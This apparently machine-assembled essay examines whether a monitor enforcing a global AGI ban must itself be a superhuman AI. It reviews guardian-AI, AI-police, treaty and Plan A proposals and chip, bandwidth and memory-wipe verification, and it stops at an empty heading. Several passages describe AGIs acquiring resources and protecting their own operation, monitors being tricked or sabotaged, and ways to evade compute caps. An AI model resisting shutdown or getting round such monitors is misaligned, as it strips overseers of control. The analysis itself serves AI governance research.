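# Does a monitor that stops AGI have to be a general superhuman AI?

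## The argument that the monitor must be what it bans

The circularity argument is an objection to proposals for a worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a ban needs a monitor, that is, all the instruments, software, AI models and people that together watch for violations. According to the objection, a monitor able to stop every attempt at AGI would need abilities at least equal to AGI's, and would therefore be as dangerous as AGI. If its builders knew how to make the monitor safe, they could have made AGI safe and would not have needed the ban.

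The objection matters because two concrete proposals for restricting AI would fail unless somebody could check that people were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft treaty that Scher and three colleagues published in 2025. The treaty would halt the development of more capable AI by controlling AI chips and restricting AI research. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI.

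### What a ban would forbid, and why

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one task or a few and needs retraining for anything else. A superintelligence would be more capable still, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Aguirre thinks such systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and replace whole companies and nations.

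*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a gradual and a sudden way that AGI could end in catastrophe. In the gradual case, AGIs take over more and more jobs and decisions until people can no longer replace them. In the sudden case, a breakthrough makes AGI much cheaper to run, or AGIs start improving their own hardware or software, and they become too powerful for people to control within a few years or less. Neither case requires malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with the agent still running. An AGI indifferent to human values would therefore tend to acquire resources and protect its own operation. Giving an AGI better goals is also hard. An AI designed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that their desires are easy to satisfy.

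An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its overseers intend. Nobody can confirm this by reading the program. Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting the weights of a neural network, an enormous set of numbers, until the system scores well on its training tasks. Aguirre compares inspecting those numbers to looking for thoughts inside a living brain. Supporters therefore want a ban mainly to hold off AGI and superintelligence until someone can build them safely.

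AI progress depends mainly on compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs an AI), algorithms (the methods by which it learns) and data (the material it learns from). Scher argues that AI would keep improving under a treaty that capped only compute, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same chips. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. This gives the monitor much more to watch, since a new training method can fit in an email, while advanced chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers.

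### The monitor's four tasks

Enforcement consists of finding the computing hardware, checking what its owners do with it, recognizing dangerous research, and coping with evaders who adapt. These tasks require very different amounts of intelligence.

Finding hardware mostly takes records, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. It can still fail. Scher rates secret data centers as the most difficult challenge in verifying limits on research, since chip-based checks can't catch a project that hides its chips. Checking how known hardware is used is a separate problem, because the same machines can serve an existing model to customers, which the draft treaty would allow, or train a stronger one, which it would prohibit.

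Recognizing dangerous research requires judgement about ideas. Scher's category of restricted research covers work that advances AI capability and may also cover work that would undermine verification, such as methods for training a model on scattered hardware. He leaves open where the boundary should lie. Even with a written boundary, a reviewer has to predict where a line of work will lead, which Scher considers inherently difficult.

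Scher describes three kinds of evader. A state might run a secret project with professional security, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. An established AI company is known to the inspectors and generally obeys the law. Rogue academics have few resources and would probably make slow progress unless they found a new paradigm. Of the three, the state is most likely to study the monitor and look for its blind spots.

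The circularity argument gets almost all its force from the research and the evaders. Counting chips does not take a superintelligence.

### The premises and the trilemma

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave an early form of the argument when considering a different policy, which was to let AGIs into society under a legal order and enforce it against the unsafe ones. They concluded that "the enforcement could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs". They reasoned that society would first have to create AGIs with the right values to do the enforcing, and that anyone able to do that should work on safe AGI directly. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had already supported the idea of a superhuman guardian that would hold off more powerful AI for a time.

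Applied to a ban, the argument runs as follows:

1. The monitor must recognize every route to AGI, including routes that nobody has yet taken.
2. Recognizing a new route takes the ability to do frontier AI research.
3. Outwitting evaders takes strategic ability at least equal to theirs.
4. A system with both abilities is an AGI or something more.
5. Such a system is as dangerous as what the ban forbids, unless it is aligned.
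6. If people could align it, the ban would lose its main reason.

The result is a trilemma. If the monitor lacks either research ability or strategic ability, some route or some evader gets past it, so it is inadequate (premises 1 to 3). If it has both, it is an AGI (premise 4), which is dangerous if unaligned (premise 5) and unnecessary if aligned (premise 6).

Premises 1 to 3 are about a monitor that includes people, while premises 4 and 5 are about an AI. An inspectorate that employed fifty leading AI researchers and some good counterintelligence officers would have both abilities without containing an AGI. The argument therefore holds only if human experts cannot supply these abilities. Today they clearly supply much of both. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. The claim that human experts are not enough becomes more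 plausible as AI systems take over AI research, which Scher expects to happen to a large extent within several years. The strength of the argument therefore depends on when it is made, but it is usually stated without a date.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. One could test premise 2 by showing unfamiliar training methods to reviewers who could not have invented them and counting how many they catch. Evidence on premise 3 could come from exercises in which one team hides a project and another hunts for it, and from the record of arms inspectors against states that cheated.

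Whether Premise 1 holds depends partly on the standard of verification one chooses. Scher counts as verification anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules, which is a much weaker standard than catching every attempt. Anyone who thinks a single missed project would be fatal will want something much closer to certainty. The premise also depends on the factual question of whether every route to AGI requires some input that inspectors can see. If every route needs thousands of advanced chips, a monitor that controls the chips can block a route without recognizing it.

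Premise 4 is only partly a matter of definition. AGI means skill at nearly all cognitive work, and the premise mentions only machine-learning research and anticipating deception. A system might be excellent at both and poor elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition, and expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The premise therefore depends on an empirical assumption, though not an unreasonable one, that any system with these two abilities would have the rest as well.

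Premise 5 mixes a conceptual point, that using an unaligned AGI as a guard does not make it safe, with an empirical one about how much harm a system can do from inside a monitor.

Premise 6 concerns the reasons for having a ban, and it is the weakest of the six. Aguirre lists dangers that would remain even if alignment were solved: a few companies or governments could use obedient AGI to take power, many more people could make weapons of mass destruction, and states could go to war to keep a rival from building AGI first. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that even if some AGIs are safe, unsafe ones can still do the damage. Even if an inspectorate had aligned its own monitor, slowly and at great expense, a company or rival state could still build an unaligned AGI in a hurry, so the inspectorate might want the ban even more. Premise 6 does hold if the ban's only purpose is to wait for a solution to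 alignment, and if that solution is cheap and everyone who builds AGI uses it.

### Breadth, level and freedom to act

The phrase "general superhuman AI" combines three separate properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Level is how well it does them compared with people. Freedom to act is what it can do without a person's approval, which depends on its permissions and connections as well as its skill.

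The best-known scheme for separating breadth from level of performance is Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain that a general system counts as "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, as "Expert" at the 90th, as "Virtuoso" at the 99th and as "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, rates as Virtuoso but narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade breadth, in steps that end with the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the DeepMind scheme treats autonomy separately, as a description of how people and the system work together, and does not include it in the test for AGI. Aguirre disagrees and defines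 AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He holds that an AI lacking at least one of them can be a controllable tool.

This disagreement about definitions affects the circularity argument. A monitor that has broad abilities and is better than any human, but can only send written reports to inspectors, is an AGI on DeepMind's definition. On Aguirre's it is not, and premise 4 fails. The monitor is equally dangerous under either label, so the argument depends mainly on premise 5, and on whether an AI of that ability would be as dangerous when limited to writing reports as it would be if it could act freely. It would probably be less dangerous, but not harmless, since its reports would decide which data centers the inspectors raid, and a system with aims of its own could use them to steer people. Sotala and Yampolskiy think outside constraints are useful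 for AI of limited intelligence but do not consider it safe to rely on them against a superhuman one.

The argument also leaves out AI that is broad but below the level the ban forbids. The leading models of 2026 are examples. They write software, read documents and answer questions in most fields, but Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important in AI research at the companies trying to automate it. Burnell and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as jagged, meaning strong in some faculties and weak in others. On the companion site to his essay, Aguirre calls today's systems highly intelligent and general but limited in autonomy, a limit that AI companies are working hard to remove.

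A monitor could use such models without breaking the ban, because the draft treaty lets companies go on serving models that already exist. Before these models existed, Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a suggestion by Carl Shulman that narrow AIs and early AGIs analyze surveillance data to make sure nobody is developing anything more advanced. In Scher's version, an AI screens all the code at high-risk organizations and flags possible violations for human inspectors. He requires that the AI be good at the relevant skills, that evaders be unable to trick it into passing forbidden work, and that it not sabotage the verification. The last condition requires alignment, which nobody can yet take for granted in current models, but it applies to a weaker system with a smaller job than the one in premise 5.

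Some circularity remains, though. Scher also proposes preventing AI chips from running models that can do restricted research, and suggests that new models might have to score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. A model that reviews frontier AI code well is likely to be good at writing it, so the best reviewer may be a model that the treaty would bar everyone else from running. The inspectorate would need an exemption to use it and would have to guard its weights against theft. Keeping such a model would be a real hazard, but a far smaller one than building a superintelligence to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

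## Proposed monitors, from a superhuman AI to a treaty inspectorate

### A superhuman guardian

Goertzel proposed a superhuman guardian, the AI Nanny, to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict or control the outcome. The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, by which he meant roughly as far above people as people are above apes. It would monitor the world through online and physical surveillance systems, decide what to do, and act through a large force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and other buildings.

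Goertzel relies on preprogrammed goals to keep the Nanny safe. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then it would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. That last goal covers a rival AGI, but it could also cover a technology for switching the Nanny off. As a safeguard, Goertzel adds a goal of staying open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its instructions. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), a later version of the proposal, also allows for a Nanny that would hold off the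 Singularity forever.

Goertzel accepts most of the circularity argument. He thinks people will become less able to monitor technology themselves and that the monitor has to be smarter than the evaders. When critics asked how the Nanny, his proposed monitor, would recognize an invention smarter than itself, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works for evaders who have only their own brains, but it is much less relevant to a group that already has an AI nearly as capable as the Nanny. Goertzel acknowledges that somebody might get past the Nanny's defenses.

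He disagrees with premise 6, the claim that people who could align the monitor would no longer need the ban. He thinks it is much easier to build an AI with fixed goals and limited intelligence than one that stays friendly while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. If so, people might be able to align the Nanny long before they could align a superintelligence, and they would have good reason to delay the superintelligence until then.

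Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably suit human beings. Goertzel's own list of goals supports their objection. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny would need an accurate picture of what billions of people value and the motivation to respect it, which is already a large part of the alignment problem.

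Goertzel concedes that specifying the goals precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it is misinterpreting. He writes that the project would carry some risk and that people should get a feel for how the system behaves before giving it much power. He replied only "Oops" when one critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after launch.

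His optimism also depended on the kind of AI he expected. He thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AGI into a Nanny if its programmers had written its goals explicitly, and harder if they didn't understand its inner workings well. Today's neural networks are much closer to the harder case, since engineers would have to train the inhibitions in and couldn't confirm by inspection that the training had worked. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument is therefore stronger for the AI that exists now.

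### Global control with narrow AI

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin accepts their objection and concludes that the guardian must not be superintelligent. He sees the problem as a contradiction: AGI must exist, because only powerful AI can prevent other people's AGI and other global catastrophes, but it must not exist, because nobody knows how to make it safe. He tries to resolve this by proposing a system that gets its power from huge amounts of data and a government's resources, and has no general intelligence of its own.

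The plan starts inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China. The service uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state, for example by breaking their codes or finding all their nuclear weapons. It then takes control of the world, sets up an "AI police" and either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along some safe path. Turchin says he is describing what a "rational" agent might do, not recommending it. He thinks starting a war against the whole world could go very wrong and would much prefer that countries form a committee at the United Nations, though he thinks even that committee would need the AI police.

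The AI police would identify every researcher and company able to work on AGI, place monitoring instruments in every capable research center, and look for early signs of illegal work. Turchin's model is predictive policing. In New Orleans, police used Palantir software to pick out potential criminals by their social network activity and then watched them more closely. Officials of the dominant state would presumably decide what to do about a suspect. Turchin wants a system without blind spots, so he accepts premise 1, that the monitor must catch every route, but he rejects premise 4, that anything able to do this must be an AGI.

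Parts of the system could stay narrow. Software that searches databases for hidden connections between people, for example, doesn't need to understand machine learning. Deciding whether a new training method breaks the ban is much harder, and Turchin does not explain how the AI police would do it. Either human specialists would have to read the research, or the software would need research ability.

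The AI needed for the conquest that comes first is even harder to call "narrow". One option Turchin suggests is a strategic planner like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. A second system would turn any real-world situation into a game for the planner. That system would have to understand politics, engineering, war and human motives, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. Turchin considers a perfect model of the world unlikely without AGI.

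People supply much of the remaining intelligence in Turchin's design. He puts the staff of the US National Security Agency at about 40,000, and several of the tools he lists would help groups of people think better together. The policing is more plausible as a result, because an agency of that size could employ the specialists that software cannot replace. But Turchin warns that a world government that later refused to build more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that did build it would face the control problem again. He also assumed that narrow AI would keep advancing while AGI lagged. The leading models of 2026 are broad, so an agency setting up an AI police today would probably start with one of them.

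### Surveillance that software sorts and people judge

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what civilization would have to do if some discovery made it easy for almost anyone to cause mass destruction. In one of his scenarios, the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who makes the final judgement and can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police.

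Bostrom estimated that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He offered the scenario to illustrate what extreme prevention might involve, and discussed the danger that a government would use such powers for oppression.

This design requires much less of the AI than Goertzel's or Turchin's, because the software only has to detect unusual scenes. Such a monitor can cover everyone on Earth without containing an AGI, provided the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary life.

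Universal surveillance could catch someone growing a dangerous virus in a kitchen because the equipment is unusual, but most AI research, such as inventing a better training algorithm, looks like any other typing. The system would have to rely on the officer who receives the recording to understand what is on the screen and recognize dangerous research, as premise 2 requires. The inspectorate would need many expert officers or a very good way of choosing which screens they looked at. Enforcing a ban on AGI this way would intrude on everybody and still miss much of the restricted research. It makes more sense to watch something that AI developers need and other people don't.

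### A treaty that watches chips and researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty with no AI overseer. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Because neither country trusts the other, each would also keep using its own intelligence services to check for cheating. Scher's later work on verification builds on this draft treaty.

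The treaty limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and lets anyone carry out smaller ones. The upper limit would have ruled out two models already in circulation, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

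To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place. That is the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later make some of these inspections unnecessary.

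By a rough calculation, the treaty protects much better against large training runs than against medium ones. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so sixteen of them at half speed would do 8 × 10^15 per second. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size could break the approval rule by reaching 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the prohibited range at 10^24.

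The treaty also restricts research because algorithms improve so quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the network design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold. To enforce the research restrictions, the inspectorate would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Scher has since collected 28 ways of verifying such restrictions.

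A rule about training methods is the most useful idea here for answering the circularity argument. In the medium-sized runs that the treaty allows, developers may use only approved methods, such as those on an allowlist. An inspector who finds a method that isn't on the list can treat it as a violation without working out whether it leads to AGI. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, and a developer might disguise a new method as an old one, but checking methods against a list is much easier than predicting the future of a research field.

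Scher and colleagues thus reject premises 2 and 3 for most purposes. They expect control of chips, backed by human investigators, to block even routes that nobody understands. But a different approach to AI might need far less computation, and they admit that the agreement would not be robust if one succeeded. Premise 1 is therefore still an objection to their treaty.

Scher and colleagues also think the treaty would work only if governments adopted it soon enough. It allows existing models to keep running, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous to run. If somebody had already trained an AI that could largely automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. The researchers judged the design technically sufficient at the end of 2025, but each stronger model that companies have released since then weakens the assumption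 that existing models are safe to run.

### A slowdown with rival inspectors

The treaty could last for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, aims for a shorter delay and lets AI progress continue during part of it. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what governments should do, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario that its author partly wrote. In it, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They locate existing chips, about 98.5 percent of them by the project's estimate, and put them in data centers that each country's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training stronger models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs around the level of top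 human geniuses and use them to work on alignment and other problems.

Plan A permits AGI under guard and forbids superintelligence until people can trust it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan, like the MIRI treaty, focuses on specialized chips and leaves phones and laptops alone.

In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each government would be responsible for the companies on its own soil, and every member of the agreement could check on the others. No world regulator would make the decisions. They put the initial cost of the verification hardware at a few billion dollars. One critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing and threaten to destroy it, but gives almost no procedure for making decisions.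 This gap is serious because American auditors might think a Chinese model had passed the ceiling while Chinese auditors disagreed, and better monitoring would not settle who was right.

Plan A takes premise 5 seriously, since its genius-level AIs might be unaligned. Their builders would confine them in data centers with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and testers would keep trying to break the security. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the confined AIs did and report suspicious behavior to human monitors. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence.

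The monitoring AIs would have roughly the same general ability as the AIs they monitored. The circularity argument therefore applies more to Plan A than to the MIRI treaty, although no single AI would run Plan A's system and people would handle the alarms. Using AIs from rival builders should make it harder for one flawed or sabotaged model to compromise the whole system, but it would help less if similar training had given all the models the same flaws.

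The two plans also treat research in nearly opposite ways. The MIRI treaty restricts dangerous research, while Plan A requires developers to make their research public. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supporter of the idea suggests that openness would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. Thousands of outside experts could look for danger, greatly reducing the burden on any official reviewer. But a covert project could read the same papers and would get most of its algorithms from them.

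The AI Futures Project accepts this partly because it does not expect any agreement to last. Arms control treaties between rivals tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a breakdown of the deal is a bigger risk than a covert project. The team's best guess is that a covert project would take more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the modeling. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think that alignment may take decades and that a short pause would be a gamble. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether one expects the treaty to last until alignment is solved.

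In Plan A, the AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of catastrophe around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy. This is similar to Goertzel's AI Nanny, except that human inspectors and confined AIs restrain AI development for years before anyone hands power to a guardian.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

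Governments had announced nothing close to either plan. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither passage provides for inspections or a count of chips. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of that line were still unsettled on November 19, the day of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that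 the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, however, that no written statement from the talks included this and that Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Sharing ways to test models could give the two countries some practice in technical cooperation, but a treaty inspectorate would need access to data centers, which none of these announcements grants.

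## Counting AI chips and checking what they run

If a treaty opened the data centers, inspectors could do much of their work by counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI needs it, people can measure it, and a few companies control the supply.

AI chips are also hard to use in secret. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and needed around 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Its successor, Colossus 2, draws 946 megawatts and has the capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database. An inspector doesn't need to understand AI to notice a building that uses as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

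### Following the chips

Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers can make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, tracking would begin in the factories, where auditors would check where every new chip goes. The auditors would need to know enough about chip manufacture to notice when the recorded output looks too small for the materials going in, but their software could be about as simple as a warehouse inventory system.

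The auditors would then follow each chip to its buyer. The two governments would tell the factories to ship only to licensed customers, and the auditors would compare what the factory sent with what the customer received. Accountants and customs officers could do this work, with detectives if a customer lies or a dealer smuggles. Sales records identify a chip's owner, who may not be its user. Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so inspectors would also need the rental contracts to find out whose model a building is running.

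Chips that companies sold before the treaty are harder to find. Inspectors would trace them through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others, and look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI already does a civilian version of this search. Globaia's *The Build-out* describes how Epoch's researchers find likely sites in company announcements, permits and applications for grid connections. They then confirm construction on satellite images and estimate capacity from the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and the substations. Image analysts and electrical engineers have the skills for this, and narrow software could sort the photographs for them.

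Public evidence would not be enough to verify a treaty. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers. Inspectors would need companies' records and the right to enter buildings. Inside a declared data center, a technician with a scanner can check serial numbers against the register and return unannounced to repeat the check. The technician also has to be able to tell a working chip from a dummy.

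Finding undeclared data centers takes the most intelligence, mostly the ordinary intelligence of spies and investigators. If a state hid 500,000 H100-equivalents, they would need about 425 megawatts, assuming they used power at the same rate as the chips in Colossus 2. On one site, they would form a data center slightly smaller than the fifth-largest on Epoch AI's list, which draws 473 megawatts. The state would probably spread them over many smaller buildings, so investigators would have to rely more on purchase records, informers and intercepted messages.

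### How much could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that investigators could trace all but 1.5 percent of existing AI chips. It also estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. This range assumes that both the diversion and American enforcement are competent, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The central estimate of hidden compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

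The branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project assumes it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That share is well below the 1.5 percent in the headline estimate, but it is still nearly half the capacity of Colossus 2. The scenario predicts that such a project would progress slowly because it would have so much less compute than the legal ones.

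All these figures are judgments, because nobody has tried to find every AI chip in an uncooperative country. The world total is also a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. One more year at that rate would bring it to 225 million, which is consistent with the newer figure. An 80 percent interval also implies an estimated one in five chance that the true share lies outside it.

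The share of the world's chips that is hidden gives a rough target for how much inspectors need to slow training on the declared ones. If 0.1 percent are hidden and inspectors make training on the rest a thousand times slower, a cheater could train about as fast on the hidden chips as on all the declared chips together. Slowing training further would bring little extra benefit. If 1 percent are hidden, a hundredfold slowdown reaches the same point.

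### Rice's theorem and the allowlist

For each declared data center, inspectors need to know whether the owner described the work accurately, whether the rules permit that work, and whether the machines did anything else. No software can examine the programs and perfectly pick out the ones that train new models, which would be the obvious way to answer these questions. This limit follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

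A rough version of the proof starts by assuming a detector that can examine any program and always tell whether running it would train a model. If we add an instruction to train a small model to the end of a program that only does arithmetic, the combined program trains a model only if the arithmetic finishes. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given arithmetic program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

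The theorem applies to superintelligent programs as well as simple ones. If premise 1 of the circularity argument means the monitor must recognize forbidden programs perfectly, no computer can do that, and making the monitor an AGI would not help.

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs with no limit on memory or running time. Real machines have limits, and an inspector can avoid the problem by restricting what may run on them. The owner of a data center could submit one version of the software that runs models, along with the weights of the approved models, and promise to run nothing else. Inspectors would then check the machines' behavior against this allowlist, much as the MIRI treaty would have them check training methods against a list. They would reject any unlisted program, even a harmless one. If the rules must allow new programs, they can require a restricted programming language,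 such as one that allows only a fixed number of steps, so that the checking software can analyze every program written in it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that run finished models on fixed software, with few outside connections and restricted physical access. It concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them too inflexible for many other uses. A treaty would have to impose similar restrictions on most of the AI industry.

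### Limiting the traffic between machines

Training produces far more network traffic than inference (running a finished model). In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group uses its own share of the data to compute how the weights should change, and the groups exchange these changes before the next step. In inference, each copy handles its own requests and sends almost nothing to the others.

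Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how much more data a group of chips must move to train DeepSeek-R1 than to run it. The model has 671 billion weights, and one full set of changes to them takes up about 1.34 trillion bytes. A group that has to send and receive one set about every ten seconds during training must move more than 100 billion bytes per second. A group of 72 chips running the finished model produces at most about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 million bytes per second, about a hundred thousand times less.

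They then tried both kinds of work on two connected servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second while a model answered text requests. Traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second during image generation, below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. They needed only simple monitoring software, which a small team could install in a couple of weeks.

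Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and cap the traffic on the slower one that carries requests and answers. Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second per rack, and a cheater wants to train a model with a trillion weights, using one byte for the change to each weight. The time to send one full update out of a rack is

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

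Ordinary training would need an exchange like this about every ten seconds. The device that enforces the cap only has to count bytes, which requires no understanding of AI research.

The cap would also force companies to pack output tokens more efficiently before sending them. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), each token normally travels with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a 72-chip group producing 720,000 tokens per second would send around 144 megabytes per second, far over the cap. Loading a model into the machines would also exceed the cap. Inspectors could allow occasional large transfers in one direction, or check the weights on their own server before the machines load them.

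Training methods that need less communication are the main threat to bandwidth limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one where servers exchanged changes only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which stood out clearly from inference traffic. Bursts from better methods might not stand out. Nobody knows how well low-communication training works on the newest and largest models across thousands of racks, so estimates of how much a cap would slow training are very uncertain.

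The experiment was also much too small to settle the question for a real data center. The owner of the machines ran the monitoring software and could easily have falsified the readings. A treaty would need separate, tamper-resistant devices on the cables and inspections for connections that bypass them. Training that fits inside a single rack would not use the limited network.

### Wiping the machines' memory

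A rack that trains on its own for several days accumulates changes to the model. Inspectors could stop this by requiring the owner to erase the rack's memory regularly and reload only approved models. To prove that the erasure is complete, the owner fills the memory with data that nobody could reproduce quickly without storing it. The inspectors then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and set a short deadline. An owner who secretly kept some of the memory for something else can't answer some of these requests in time.

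Wiping memory is still slow. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from experiments on Nvidia H200 chips that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow to write. Without disks, wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the units that make up a rack, would take about 43 minutes. Moving the disks outside the racks would therefore make wiping much faster and avoid the problem of hidden spare capacity on the disks.

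Wipes work best together with a traffic limit, since a cheater has to get the accumulated changes out before the next wipe erases them. If all the trays in a rack could be wiped at the same time, a 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3 percent of the machines' time. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack could still send out up to 864 billion bytes between wipes, most of the trillion-byte update in the earlier example. Wiping every four hours would cut that to at most 144 billion bytes, but would take up about 18 percent of the machines' time. Faster wiping would make the combination much more attractive.

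### Replaying a random sample

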